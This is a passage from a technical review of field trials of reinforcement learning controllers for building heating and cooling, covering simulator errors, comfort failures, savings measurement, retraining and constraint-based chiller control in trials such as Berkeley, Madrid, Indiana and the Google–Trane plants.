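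Average prediction error can miss such a fault because the policy chooses by comparing actions. A model that predicts every outcome one degree too warm still gets the differences between actions right. If a model is accurate for most fan speeds but badly wrong for a few, its average error may be small, but training favors actions with high scores and may well lead the policy to those few speeds. Test data from an old controller make this harder to notice because that controller may hardly ever have used them.

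The team increased its data from one month to three and compared three training models. The table gives each model's errors under random fan speeds and shows how the resulting policies performed relative to ordinary rules. The performance score combines energy cost, discomfort and abrupt changes in fan speed.

| Training model | Mean error | Largest error | Best run, final score | Average score |
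|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal circuit | 2.2°C | 5.7°C | 7% better | 1% worse |
| LightGBM | 1.6°C | 14.7°C | 14% better | 134% worse |
| Neural network | 2.6°C | 25.4°C | 11% better | 84% worse |
| The virtual building itself | none | none | 24% better | 25% better |

The averages cover six training runs that differed only in their random starting values. LightGBM had the smallest mean error and produced the best single policy of the simplified models, but its policies had the worst average. The thermal circuit never made a very large error, and its policies were the most consistent of the three. Guo, Fu and colleagues report a 29.5% advantage for the policy trained in the virtual building, but this comes from its best episode. The advantage is 24% when calculated from its final score, which can be compared with the other three.

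The best-run column is also optimistic because the researchers identified the best run by scoring all six in the virtual building. The owner of a real building would have to try several policies on the occupants to do the same, so the averages may be a better guide to the risk of installing one policy untested. Even the policy trained without any model error allowed six times as much discomfort as the rules did, in exchange for a lower energy cost. That trade-off comes from the weights in the score, not from the simulator.

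A simulator that leaves out too much of a building can also get its thermal response badly wrong. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained deep Q-networks in four thermal circuits and tested them for a week in a detailed simulation of a commercial building in New York State. The most detailed circuit had separate branches for the outer walls, roof, floor and inner walls. Its policy followed the occupancy schedule, though with wider temperature swings than intended. The simpler circuits dropped the roof, then the floor, then the inner walls. Their policies left the building consistently too cold or too warm because the circuits represented its thermal mass poorly.

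In the Columbia house, by contrast, too little thermal mass did no harm, probably because the task was easier and the error smaller. The house policies started from full EnergyPlus models and only had to hold a setpoint. The commercial building had to move between 15–17°C when empty and 20–22°C when occupied, and the simplest circuits left out whole parts of the structure. Nobody has yet tested the same range of simplifications in a real building, so it is hard to say where between these two cases simplification starts to do harm.

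### Hot days in Berkeley

Comfort did fail in a test room at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, set up a 60-square-meter room as an office with six desks and six heated mannequins. A deep Q-network controlled the cooling from August to October 2023. Every 15 minutes during working hours, it chose one of two outdoor-air damper openings and one of two chilled-water temperatures, giving four possible actions. The team had planned to let it control the fan as well, but the extra combinations made training very difficult.

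The simulator combined a thermal circuit model of the room (RMSE of 0.54°C) with a Modelica model of the cooling equipment (errors below 10%). The team trained the policy on four days chosen to cover a wide range of temperatures. Repeated training runs sometimes gave inconsistent results.

The policy ran for nine days and the rule-based baseline for 22. On days that averaged below 24°C outdoors, the policy opened the damper to cool the room with outdoor air and ran the chiller at the warmer, more efficient water temperature. The team estimated the saving at 16.8%, using a regression that compared the controllers at equal outdoor temperatures. The baseline kept the damper at its minimum opening of 20% all day. An ordinary rule that opens the damper when the outdoor air is cool would have captured some of that saving, so the 16.8% partly reflects a weak baseline.

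The evidence for the hot-weather failure comes from only three days above the limit, two with RL and one with the baseline. In the paper's example, the policy used outdoor air and warmer water in the morning, which worked until the day heated up. By the afternoon the room was too warm and needed colder water, but the policy did not lower the water setpoint. After an hour, a safety rule that monitored the room temperature lowered it.

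The team could not determine the cause but offers several possibilities. The training days may have included too little hot weather, which would be distribution shift. The system may also have entered a state that was rare or absent in the simulator, in which the room misses its setpoint, warmer air returns to the cooling coil, and the coil then needs even colder water. Or training may not have found a good policy, and simulator mismatch may have contributed.

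Poor training is a separate cause of failure from the usual ones. A policy can be bad because the algorithm stopped at a poor solution, even when the simulator is accurate, the reward sensible and the weather familiar. Replaying the hot day in the simulator, as in the 17°C example, would have helped to distinguish poor training from simulator mismatch, but the paper doesn't report this test.

Its follow-up simulations do show that a deep Q-network can fail in this way. The team trained a new network with 48 actions on the weather of July 2023 and tested it on August in the same simulator, so there was no simulator mismatch. On some hot days the network opened the damper fully, and the room sometimes reached about 25°C against a setpoint of 22.2°C.

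Guo, Ham and colleagues compared the deep Q-network with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that outputs any value within a range and so does not have to score a list of combinations. The second algorithm kept the room between 21 and 23°C. The deep Q-network used 74% more energy, partly because it often chilled the water more than necessary. These results make poor training a more plausible explanation of the failure in the real room, but they can't confirm it, because the network there had only four actions to choose from, which should have been much easier to learn. The researchers leave tests of the better algorithm in real buildings to future work.

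### Sun and showers in Madrid

Manjavacas and colleagues tested one policy in a real building, an occupied three-story house in Madrid, where it controlled the underfloor heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, it set the temperature of the water from a heat pump and opened or closed the valves to seven zones. They trained the policy in an EnergyPlus simulation of the house using truncated quantile critics, a relative of soft actor-critic that discards the most optimistic estimates of future reward.

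In a simulated heating season, the policy mostly kept temperatures within the comfort range, but one bedroom fell as much as 2°C below it in the coldest months. In the real house, the only reported deviations were brief peaks of less than a degree above the range, in a bathroom and dressing area. Because the real trial took place in mild spring weather, this doesn't show that the real house was easier to control than the simulated one.

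The main discrepancy was that rooms kept warming, or cooled only slowly, after the policy had closed their valves, especially a living room with a large glass front. The team concludes that sunshine was mainly responsible and that the simulator did not reproduce it accurately. This is plausible, but the closed valves show only that the policy had stopped adding heat, not that it had stopped early enough. A heated floor keeps releasing warmth for hours, and a better forecast of the sun might have led the policy to close the valves in the morning. Measuring the heat flowing from the floor could have separated its effect from the sun's.

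The policy's inputs also differed between the simulator and the house. Two measurements used in the first round of training, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump, were not available in the house, so the team had to train new policies without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed from the weather file, so the team adjusted the simulated weather, which improved performance in the house.

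Indoor humidity was harder to correct. It rose suddenly when people showered and left the bathroom door open, which the simulated household never did. An analysis of the policy in the simulator ranked humidity among the strongest influences on its actions, along with indoor temperature and the time of day and year. A shower could therefore create conditions absent from training and change the heating, even though the need for heat was the same. The team extended the building model so that bursts of moisture could spread from room to room.

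These repairs qualify the paper's statement that the policy moved to the house without fine-tuning. The policy did no learning in the house, but the team compared the house with the simulator, corrected the simulator and trained again. The results reported for the fortnight are those of the retrained policy, and a first attempt would probably have done worse.

The Madrid trial had no real baseline. The team explains that switching controllers in an occupied house that heats and cools slowly would carry heat over from one test to the next and might make the residents uncomfortable. It also says that simulation had already established the savings over ordinary control, but the simulations in the paper compare RL algorithms only with one another. The trial therefore provides evidence about comfort and installation, but not about savings. The team plans tests against ordinary controllers in future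 heating seasons.

### Lost connections

In several of these buildings, the most frequent problems were unrelated to the simulator. *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) compared RL with two predictive controllers for more than five months in a real test building. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL algorithm was again soft actor-critic. Most control failures came from the application programming interface (API), the software link through which a controller exchanges data and commands with the building. These integration faults could have stopped any controller that used the link.

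All three controllers maintained acceptable indoor conditions. RL used 48% less energy than the baseline. A predictive controller that planned separately for rooms and for the central equipment saved slightly more, over 50%, but lost performance when its two levels lacked information about each other. The other predictive controller, which uses a neural network trained in advance to make its decisions, saved 30.6%. Three such different methods rarely all save this much, which suggests that the baseline was wasteful.

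In the Swiss office, the policy ran on a remote computer, which had to send a signal that changed every 30 seconds to keep control of the valve. If the connection failed, the building's default controller took over automatically. The second policy lost its connection often, on several days for much longer than 2.5 hours. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the losses to outside causes and exclude every day with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection.

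Leaving out days with long connection failures is a reasonable way to judge the policy, and the paper explains the choice. But the 68% describes performance when the connection mostly worked, while a building owner would also have the days when it failed. Even the days that remain may include up to 2.5 hours of default control.

The weak point in Madrid was the relays' Wi-Fi connection. Residential valve controls usually sit in a metal box in the wall, which blocks part of the signal. If a relay lost its connection when the policy sent a command, the valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. The simulator also assumed that valves move instantly, while real ones take a minute or two, but this made no practical difference with decisions 30 minutes apart.

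Because the underfloor system responded slowly, residents who turned up a setpoint and felt no change sometimes turned it up again, another problem that the simulator had not included. The team advised residents about the delay, but the residents did not follow the advice consistently.

### A stronger baseline at Oak Ridge

The savings in Berkeley depended partly on a baseline that never used free cooling. An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee compared RL with a stronger baseline. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) reports three field tests in a commercial test building, one each of a conventional controller, RL, and rules from Guideline 36, a set of efficient control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. One of these rules, trim and respond, relaxes a setpoint a little at a time until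 rooms need more heating or cooling, then moves it back.

The Guideline 36 rules cut hourly energy use by 45% compared with the conventional controller, and RL cut it by 66%. The rules therefore achieved more than two-thirds of RL's reduction without any learning. RL used 38% less energy than Guideline 36, calculated as (55 − 34)/55.

The researchers then used a calibrated model of the building to estimate savings over a full year, which came to 42% for Guideline 36 and 54% for RL. RL's advantage over Guideline 36 therefore fell to 21%. The model's estimate was much closer to the field result for Guideline 36 than for RL. One building can't run three controllers at once, so the weather during the RL test may have suited the policy. Or the model may represent the policy's effects less accurately. These results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, but they show that a saving measured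 in a field test may be a poor forecast of the saving over a year.

### Which model errors mattered

A moderate error in heat loss did not harm comfort in the Columbia house, nor did a short valve delay in Madrid. In both cases the policy could measure the room and correct itself before the error grew. Errors did damage when they taught the policy a wrong response, as with the LightGBM model's cool room at low fan speed, or gave it readings unlike those in training, as with the humidity in Madrid. In Berkeley, a missing combination of heat and high cooling demand may have had the same effect. An RMSE of half a degree could not show in advance whether a policy would work. The Swiss and Berkeley room models had almost the same error, but only one of the two policies coped with hot afternoons.

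This suggests that developers should test a simulator with unusual actions before training a controller in it. They can run the real fan slowly for an hour, or close a valve that is normally open, and check whether the simulator predicts the change. Such a test takes less work than building a more detailed model of the whole building.

The evidence on energy is weaker, mainly because the tests are short and use different baselines. The table shows the three trials above with reported dates and three tests in homes that Mulayim and colleagues list.

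| Test | Training model | Days under RL | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss office, 2023 | Thermal circuit | 49, before exclusions | Real, 6 days | 68% less temperature violation |
| Berkeley test room, 2023 | Thermal circuit and Modelica | 9 | Real, 22 days | 16.8% less energy on mild days |
| Madrid house, 2026 | EnergyPlus | 13 | None | Comfort mostly kept |
| Tennessee house, 2020 | Thermal circuit | 5 | Simulated | 11–21% lower cost |
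| Swiss residential unit, 2022 | Neural network | 5 | Real | 27% less energy |
| Swiss residential unit, 2025 | Neural network with physical constraints | 30 | Real | 26–32% less energy |

None of these tests covers a full heating or cooling season with one policy. The Madrid test did not run during the coldest months, when the simulator predicted the most discomfort. Before the month-long trial in an Indiana house, the published RL tests in homes that Mulayim and colleagues could find totaled 43 days.

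Research buildings also have unusually good support. Three of the six tests took place in demonstration buildings in Dübendorf, where sensors are plentiful and engineers are nearby. When the water temperature changed there in July 2023, the researchers trained a new policy within days. In an ordinary office, the old policy might have run for months before anyone noticed that it no longer matched the equipment.

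## Building trials of controllers that learn from the building's own data

A controller can also learn from a building's own records, which avoids errors from a hand-built simulator, such as the poorly modeled sunshine in Madrid. But it still has to predict the effects of heating or cooling, and records of normal operation may contain little evidence about those effects.

Mulayim and colleagues tested this approach in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC*). Their RL controller ran the heat pump from 23 January to 23 February 2025. MPC and the ordinary thermostat had alternated in the same house two winters earlier.

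### From Gnu-RL to Ibex-RL

Mulayim and colleagues first planned to use Gnu-RL, a 2019 method that learns to copy an existing controller from that controller's records and then keeps learning while it runs the equipment. Its predictive model is a set of linear equations whose coefficients have no physical meaning, and an engineer has to choose how to weight comfort against energy. The team found the plan unworkable "due to practical limitations" and had to modify the method to make it stable and effective, but they give few details. They made the change before the trial began, so it was not a rollback.

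The modified version, Ibex-RL, predicts temperature with an extended form of the one-room heat equation:

C × dT/dt = (Tm − T)/Rm + (Tout − T)/Rout + COP × Php + η × Pbh + A × I

T is the indoor temperature, and Tm, which the model treats as constant, is the temperature of the house's thermal mass. Rm and Rout are the thermal resistances from the indoor air to the mass and to the outdoors. Php is the heat pump's electrical power, and COP is the heat it delivers per unit of electricity. Pbh is the power of the electric backup heater, and η is its efficiency. I is the intensity of sunshine, and A is the solar aperture, which converts that intensity into heat entering the house.

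Every hour, the controller plans the next 24 hours by choosing the powers that minimize the sum of this cost over all the hours:

½q(T − Ttarget)² + ½a × Php² + ½b × Pbh²

The weights q, a and b determine how much the plan avoids discomfort, heat pump use and backup heat. Together with six quantities in the temperature model, that makes nine unknowns, and Ibex-RL fits them all at once to a month of records from November 2023. For the recorded hours, it works out what it would have done and adjusts the unknowns to reduce

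(error in next temperature)² + λ × (difference from the recorded power)²

The team set λ to 1,000, so copying the old controller's power took priority over predicting temperature. The method can make these adjustments because it calculates how a slight change in each unknown would alter the best plan.

During the trial, the program updated the temperature model every midnight from recent prediction errors and updated the three weights from an estimated reward. The reward was the negative of a cost in dollars: $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, $0.80 per kilowatt of peak power, and $3 per hour for every degree away from the target. The target was 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m.

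### What steady temperatures leave unknown

Nobody deliberately changed the setpoint during the training month, and it is hard to learn how a house heats and cools from data recorded at a steady temperature. When T is constant, the left side of the temperature equation is zero, so any value of C fits. The mass temperature Tm and resistance Rm are also hard to estimate separately. In a house at 21°C, a mass at 22°C with a resistance of 1°C per kilowatt supplies 1 kW of heat, and so does a mass at 26°C with a resistance of 5°C per kilowatt. If the house cools to 18°C, the first model predicts 4 kW from the mass and the second predicts 1.6 kW.

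The fitted values suggest that something like this happened. The team's hand-calibrated MPC model had a mass temperature of 20.6°C and an outdoor resistance of 2.04°C per kilowatt, while the RL model had 26.25°C and 1.07°C per kilowatt. With the house at 20°C and the outdoor air at 0°C, the RL model predicts that the house loses 18.7 kW to the outdoors and gains 5.8 kW from the mass. The MPC model predicts a loss of 9.8 kW and a gain of 0.6 kW. The RL model's errors partly cancel, so its predictions can look reasonable under familiar conditions. On validation data, the average temperature error was 0.64°C for RL and 0.41°C for MPC. Nobody knows the house's true values, so the MPC model is only a rough standard.

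The team had trained the MPC model on records with setback periods, when the house cooled and heated up again. According to Mulayim and colleagues, changing the setpoints gives a model more information about the house, but the records no longer show the ordinary behavior that the policy is supposed to copy. They chose to copy ordinary behavior because a policy that starts out like the old controller is less likely to do something unsafe.

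They also found that a model with low prediction error can still be bad. Models trained with some settings predicted temperature more accurately but seemed to greatly underestimate the effect of the heating. The team noticed this by simulating an hour of heating at full power, and rejected those settings.

During the trial, the model's solar aperture turned negative, so it predicted that sunshine would cool the house. Steady temperatures and fitting temperatures and past actions at the same time probably both contributed. MPC did not have this problem because it used a separate model to estimate heat from sunshine and other unmeasured sources.

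### Why the house started cold

For the first several days, the policy chose setpoints that were too low. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to weights that were still adapting. The prices in the reward support that explanation, because a policy that had fully learned this reward would have stayed close to the target. In the MPC model, keeping the house one degree cooler reduces the heat it needs by 1/2.04 + 1/1.06, or about 1.4 kW. Even if all this heat came from the expensive backup heater, the saving would be about 21 cents an hour, plus roughly 5 cents from lower peak power, while the discomfort would cost $3.

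But the controller planned with the squared cost, which always accepts some discomfort. Suppose only the heat pump is running, holding the target takes P₀ kilowatts of electricity, and each degree below it saves k kilowatts. Minimizing the cost then gives a shortfall of

Ttarget − T = a × k × P₀ / (q + a × k²)

If a, q and k are all 0.5, the house settles 0.8°C below target when P₀ is 2 kW and 1.6°C below when it is 4 kW. The shortfall grows as the weather gets colder. On one cold day in the trial, the policy did hold the daytime setpoint at 19°C instead of 20°C, though the high weight on backup heat could also have caused this.

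The midnight updates moved the weights in the right direction. The comfort weight q rose, the backup weight b stayed high, and the heat pump weight a fell almost to zero, the lowest value the planning software allowed. The paper treats this as successful learning because the heat pump is efficient and the backup heater is not. The reward's prices also imply this result, since a few cents of electricity is small next to $3 of discomfort. But when a is close to zero, the policy puts almost no weight on saving heat pump electricity. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the residents would really pay $3 an hour to avoid one degree of discomfort.

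Every 12 hours, MPC instead set the weight on discomfort to the lowest value that would keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. It then multiplied that weight by 1.1 for the day and 0.2 for the night, factors the team had found by experiment.

### A thermostat between the plan and the heat pump

The controller planned the heat pump's power in kilowatts, but the team could not set that power directly. Instead, they sent the thermostat the temperature that the model predicted for the next hour, rounded to the nearest half degree, and assumed that the heat pump would use roughly the planned power to reach it.

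The heat pump often used less energy than planned. The model used the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. When the thermostat's sensor reached the setpoint, the thermostat stopped the heat pump, even if the duct was still too cool. Suppose the plan calls for 4 kW for an hour and the thermostat stops the heat pump after 30 minutes. A model trained as if the house had received all 4 kWh would underestimate the effect of each kWh by half. The team knew about the mismatch but preferred the duct sensor because it had finer resolution and represented the whole house better.

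These faults have different causes, and the trial's measurements don't fully separate them.

| Fault | Most likely cause | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady temperatures in the training data | Thin data, leading to mismatch in the learned model | The house's true values are unknown |
| Cold first days | Incomplete training | Model errors may have contributed |
| Negative solar term | Mismatch in the learned model | Wrong records of heating may have caused it |
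| Heat pump weight near zero | The prices in the reward | May be correct for these residents |
| Less power than planned | Integration fault | A wrong temperature prediction would also produce a wrong setpoint |
| Sensors in different places | Integration fault | The team chose this arrangement knowingly |

Refitting the model with the heat pump's measured power could help explain why the solar term is negative. If the term became positive, the incorrect heating records would be the likely cause, but if it stayed negative, the lack of variation in the data would be a better explanation.

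### Three complaints

The residents could fill in a survey whenever they were uncomfortable, and did so three times. The first complaint came on the second day, while the policy was still choosing low setpoints. The others came on 13 and 15 February, when it was −11°C and 0°C outdoors, respectively. Both times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were 18°C, which matched the preference the residents had given for that time.

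A temperature alarm could have detected the first problem but not the later ones, because the house was then at its target temperature. The target may have been wrong, which would be reward misspecification, or the residents may have felt colder than usual on those days. In either case, only the residents could have reported the problem.

A lack of complaints is harder to interpret, because uncomfortable residents may put on a sweater or not bother with a survey. The paper also doesn't report the number of complaints under the ordinary thermostat, so three complaints in a month can't show that RL was worse. The team saw no similar discomfort at the start of the MPC test, but points out that developing an MPC often causes discomfort before the test begins, through setpoint experiments and manual tuning.

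The team also calculated the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD), a standard estimate of the share of a large group who would find the conditions uncomfortable. PPD never falls below 5%. Based on the return-duct temperature, it averaged 7.6% with the ordinary thermostat, 9.3% with MPC and 14.0% with RL, and peaked at 22%, 25% and 29%, respectively.

Measured by the thermostat's own sensor, RL's average falls to 10.0%, a level practitioners usually accept. Mulayim and colleagues consider this the fairer test of what the policy was meant to do, but they report the figure only for RL, so it can't be compared with 7.6% or 9.3%. They also regard the duct temperature as the better measure of the whole house, which is where the residents live.

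### How much of the saving came from a cooler house

The three controllers ran in different weather, so the team fitted a curve to each one's daily electricity use:

E = (β₀ + β₁ × average outdoor temperature) / COP

They used 65 days of data for the ordinary thermostat and 23 days each for MPC and RL, then compared the areas under the curves between −7 and 5°C. This adjusts for the weather but not for the indoor temperature, so a controller can appear to save energy by leaving the house cold. For a second comparison, they replaced the outdoor temperature in the formula with the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. The table lists daily averages, which are the areas divided by the 12-degree range.

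| Comparison | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outdoor temperature | 55.8 kWh | 44.7 kWh (20% less) | 43.5 kWh (22% less) |
| Same indoor–outdoor difference | 51.2 kWh | 44.7 kWh (12.7% less) | 47.4 kWh (7.3% less) |

RL saved slightly more than MPC before the adjustment and less after it. Well over half of RL's apparent saving came from keeping the house cooler.

The 95% confidence interval for RL's saving is 14–30% before the adjustment and about −1% to 15% after it, so the trial does not rule out that RL saved nothing at equal comfort. MPC's adjusted interval is narrower and has an upper end of 20%. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fitted curves, not changes in the house or its residents over the two years between the ordinary thermostat's test and RL's.

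A simple schedule could have produced part of the unadjusted saving. The paper gives the ordinary thermostat's setpoint as a constant 21°C, while the schedule for RL and MPC averages about 19.4°C. According to the first curve, the house needed no heating under the ordinary thermostat at 15.2°C outdoors. At −1°C, the middle of the range, it is 16.2 degrees colder than that, and the heat needed is proportional to this difference. Keeping the house 1.6 degrees cooler would therefore save about 10%. The real effect would be somewhat smaller because a house takes time to cool at night.

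### Labor in homes

Whether these controllers are worth using depends partly on labor costs, but only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report costs or discuss related problems. The Indiana team reported that developing its RL controller took about 45 days of a doctoral student's time. That excludes around 150 student-days of work on sensors, software and other infrastructure already done for the MPC experiment.

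The team also estimated the work needed to equip another house:

| Task | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Installing sensors and connections | 4 days | 4 days |
| Setting up the model structure | 1 day | 1 day |
| Fitting and tuning | 4 days | 1 day |
| Total | 9 days | 6 days |

The estimate of two days to set up and tune RL comes from a simulated building, so a real house might take longer. The total also leaves out maintenance. During the Indiana trial, failures in the measurement system and outside software links interrupted RL five times, for about seven days in all. Each repair took half a day to two days, so the five together took 2.5 to 10 days. A single month with many failures could therefore cancel the three days that RL saves during installation. MPC depends on similar links, but it doesn't learn during operation, so faults can't corrupt its learning.

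Neither controller is close to paying for itself in an ordinary home. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time can cost over $1,000, which equals several years of energy savings. The team also reused its MPC code for cooling in the same house without manual tuning. Setup took only two days, but the model was too inaccurate to deliver similar savings.

For future trials, the team recommends that the software read each setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result. The team also suggests choosing the initial weights by scoring them with the reward function on past weather, instead of copying the old controller. This might avoid a cold start, but the policy could miss useful behavior in the old controller's records, such as avoiding backup heat.

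### Retraining as the seasons change

A one-month winter trial shows little about how a learned policy performs in spring or summer. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) used a model built with data from Vanderbilt University's campus in Nashville to compare a fixed policy with one that kept retraining. The fixed policy's performance fell significantly over time, while the retrained policy adapted.

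A later version of the method, described in *An End-to-End Relearning Framework for Building Energy Optimization* (Naug, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), retrains only when performance drops. The outer of its two loops runs the building and fits a straight line to recent rewards. The program starts retraining if the line slopes downward, explains more than 65% of the variation and is statistically significant (p < 0.05). For weather changes, it checks windows of six hours and two hours.

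The inner loop updates neural networks that predict energy use, room temperatures and damper positions, using only the last 18 to 36 hours of data. Training on so little data could easily make the networks less accurate under older conditions, so the loop penalizes changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier data. Other networks forecast the weather two or three days ahead. The policy is then trained in ten parallel copies of this learned simulator before it controls the building again.

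In a simulated five-zone building, the team trained the system on three months of data and tested it for a year with Nashville weather. The system detected 75 changes in weather, setpoints, heat from occupants or combinations of these. Retraining took 60–80% less time than with two common RL algorithms that learned while running the building, and the building used less energy. Rewards were best in spring, when the weather was mild and steady, and autumn was the most difficult season because the weather changed often.

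The policy retrained 8 to 16 times a week, even late in the year. Naug and colleagues take this as a sign that it retained too little of what it had learned. Even eight retrainings a week would be over 400 a year, far more than the 75 changes, and the paper does not explain the difference. False alarms are one possible explanation, because the reward subtracts energy use and so falls when a cold front arrives, even if the policy is still making the best possible choices.

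The same test could miss slow changes. If a chiller loses 5% of its efficiency over six months, it loses about 0.007% in six hours, which ordinary variation would hide. The test also would not detect a badly chosen reward, because the policy could score well while people complained. Residents' reports and reward monitoring therefore detect different faults.

Naug's 2022 thesis, *Deep learning methods applied to modeling and policy optimization in large buildings*, reports that the method has also run in a real campus building. But the year-long seasonal results come from the simulated building, so they don't show that retraining would keep a real one comfortable for a year.

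### A valve controller that has not yet moved a valve

The hotel valve controller by Ali and colleagues also learns from the building's records, on a small computer on site. It has run only in shadow mode so far, so its effect on comfort and energy is still unknown. Its safeguards and shadow results still show what a team can check before handing over control.

Learning can't change any of the system's safety limits. A valve can move at most 10 percentage points per cycle from the last command it carried out, whether that came from RL or the ordinary controller, so it can't jump suddenly when one takes over from the other. This limit also delays useful actions, since opening a valve from 20% to 80% takes at least six cycles, or half an hour. Another rule makes the controller hold a position for three cycles and ignore changes smaller than 2%.

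A unit may leave shadow mode after at least five hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40%, or if an operator approves it. Control returns automatically to the ordinary controller if the measured rate reaches 60%. In an early simulation of one unit, the violation rate was 57% under the recorded control and 42% under RL, so the ordinary controller might also have failed a much stricter threshold.

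The current version learns every night at 2 a.m. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one already in use, and the program scores the new policy on data from Sundays left out of training. The penalty seems necessary, because in a replay of old data without it and related corrections, the policy's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the ordinary controller's. But the penalty also limits how much the new policy can improve on the old one.

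The shadow trial of the first version began on 19 September 2026 and covers 104 units in one hotel. Its proposed valve openings generally rose with room temperature (a correlation of 0.55), as they should. It also revealed three problems:

- On fan-coil units, which heat or cool single rooms, the policy tended to switch between extreme valve positions. It had never trained on units that measured only the room temperature.
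- In 23% of fan-coil readings the fan was off, while the training data had treated the fans as always on.
- The energy meter needed repair, so the team could not yet evaluate energy use.

The first problem looks like distribution shift. The second, the missing fan status, is a flaw in the training records that could make a model wrong about what an open valve does when no air is moving. The last is an integration fault. Shadow mode can reveal all three without affecting guests, but it can't show whether the room would become comfortable if the valve followed the policy.

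To measure savings later, the team predicts how much energy the building would have used under its ordinary controls. The saving for a day is

S = predicted energy under ordinary control − measured energy

The team made the prediction using a regression on weather and other data, fitted only to days under ordinary control. At another hotel, the predicted total for 46 days not used in the fitting was within 0.07% of the actual total. Daily errors were much larger, typically 9–13%, so overestimates and underestimates must have largely canceled out.

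The model's errors do not always cancel out. In a separate 43-day check, the model had an average bias of 7.85%, above the team's limit of 5%. The team attributes this to a change in the building, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier for the same peak heat and moisture in the outdoor air. If such a change happened during an RL trial, the method could wrongly count it as a saving or a loss. Retraining the model on a longer history of ordinary operation reduced the total error on another test period from 6.1% to 1.4%.

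Ali and colleagues calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks. Measuring a 5% saving with the same relative precision would take about four months. At the more usual 95% confidence, the range after four weeks would be roughly twice as wide, from about zero to 20%.

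## The chiller-plant trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane

Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building management systems, tried RL on two plants much larger than the single heat pump in the Indiana trial. In these plants, three chillers and their pumps and towers have to work together. Luo and colleagues describe the faults that appeared during live operation, how the team found them and what it changed. All the authors worked for the three companies, so the savings are the developers' own figures, but the paper is unusually open about what went wrong.

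The team called its controller BCOOLER and adapted it from the system that Google had used to cool its data centers.

### The plants and their limits

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites the baseline controller was a set of fixed rules, called a sequence of operations, that Trane had programmed.

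BCOOLER sent twelve values every five minutes. At one of the sites they were:

| Setting | Values sent | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint of each chiller | 3 | 40–52°F |
| Number of chillers running normally | 1 | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1 | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 1 | 40–100°F |
| Condenser water flow | 1 | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser water pumps | 1 | 1–3 |
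| Chilled-water pressure difference | 1 | 12.5–20 psi |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 | 1–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 1 | 0–3 |
| Free-cooling water setpoint | 1 | 42–52°F |

In free cooling, cold outdoor air cools the water without the chillers' compressors. BCOOLER always sent all twelve values, and the plant used only those that applied at the time.

The controller also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations, the sensor readings that came later. The team could guarantee the action constraints, such as a maximum setpoint, because a program can check a command before sending it. It couldn't guarantee an observation constraint, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, because the water temperature also depends on the weather and the building.

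Some limits were complicated. One had this form:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values that the facility manager could change. If h₁ is lower than l₁, the formula describes a limit that falls as the reading o₁ rises. For example, suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, l₁ is 50°F, h₁ is 42°F, l₂ is 60°F, h₂ is 80°F, and h₃ is 52°F. The limit is then 52°F when it is 60°F outdoors, 49°F at 70°F, and 45°F at 80°F or above.

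### From 100,000 candidates to one command

At each step, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints and had one minute to choose one. Most were close to the previous command, with a few farther away in case the plant needed a large change. Without the constraints, even a coarse grid with four values for each continuous setting would have produced about 10 million combinations.

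Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate. Each network used the 50 measurements and the 12 proposed values to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value each of the 24 constrained readings would reach. The networks had the same structure but started from different random values and received the training data in different orders. The spread of their predictions gave a rough measure of uncertainty.

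BCOOLER kept a candidate only if every constrained reading passed a cautious test. For an upper limit u, the test is

μc + α × σc ≤ u

Here, μc is the networks' average prediction of the reading, σc is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α was 1. BCOOLER usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest μE + α × σE, the predicted power plus its uncertainty.

The table shows three invented candidates with a limit of 45°F on the supply water.

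| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | 44.5°F | 510 kW |
| B | 480 ± 40 kW | 44.2 ± 0.6°F | 44.8°F | 520 kW |
| C | 470 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 45.2°F | removed |

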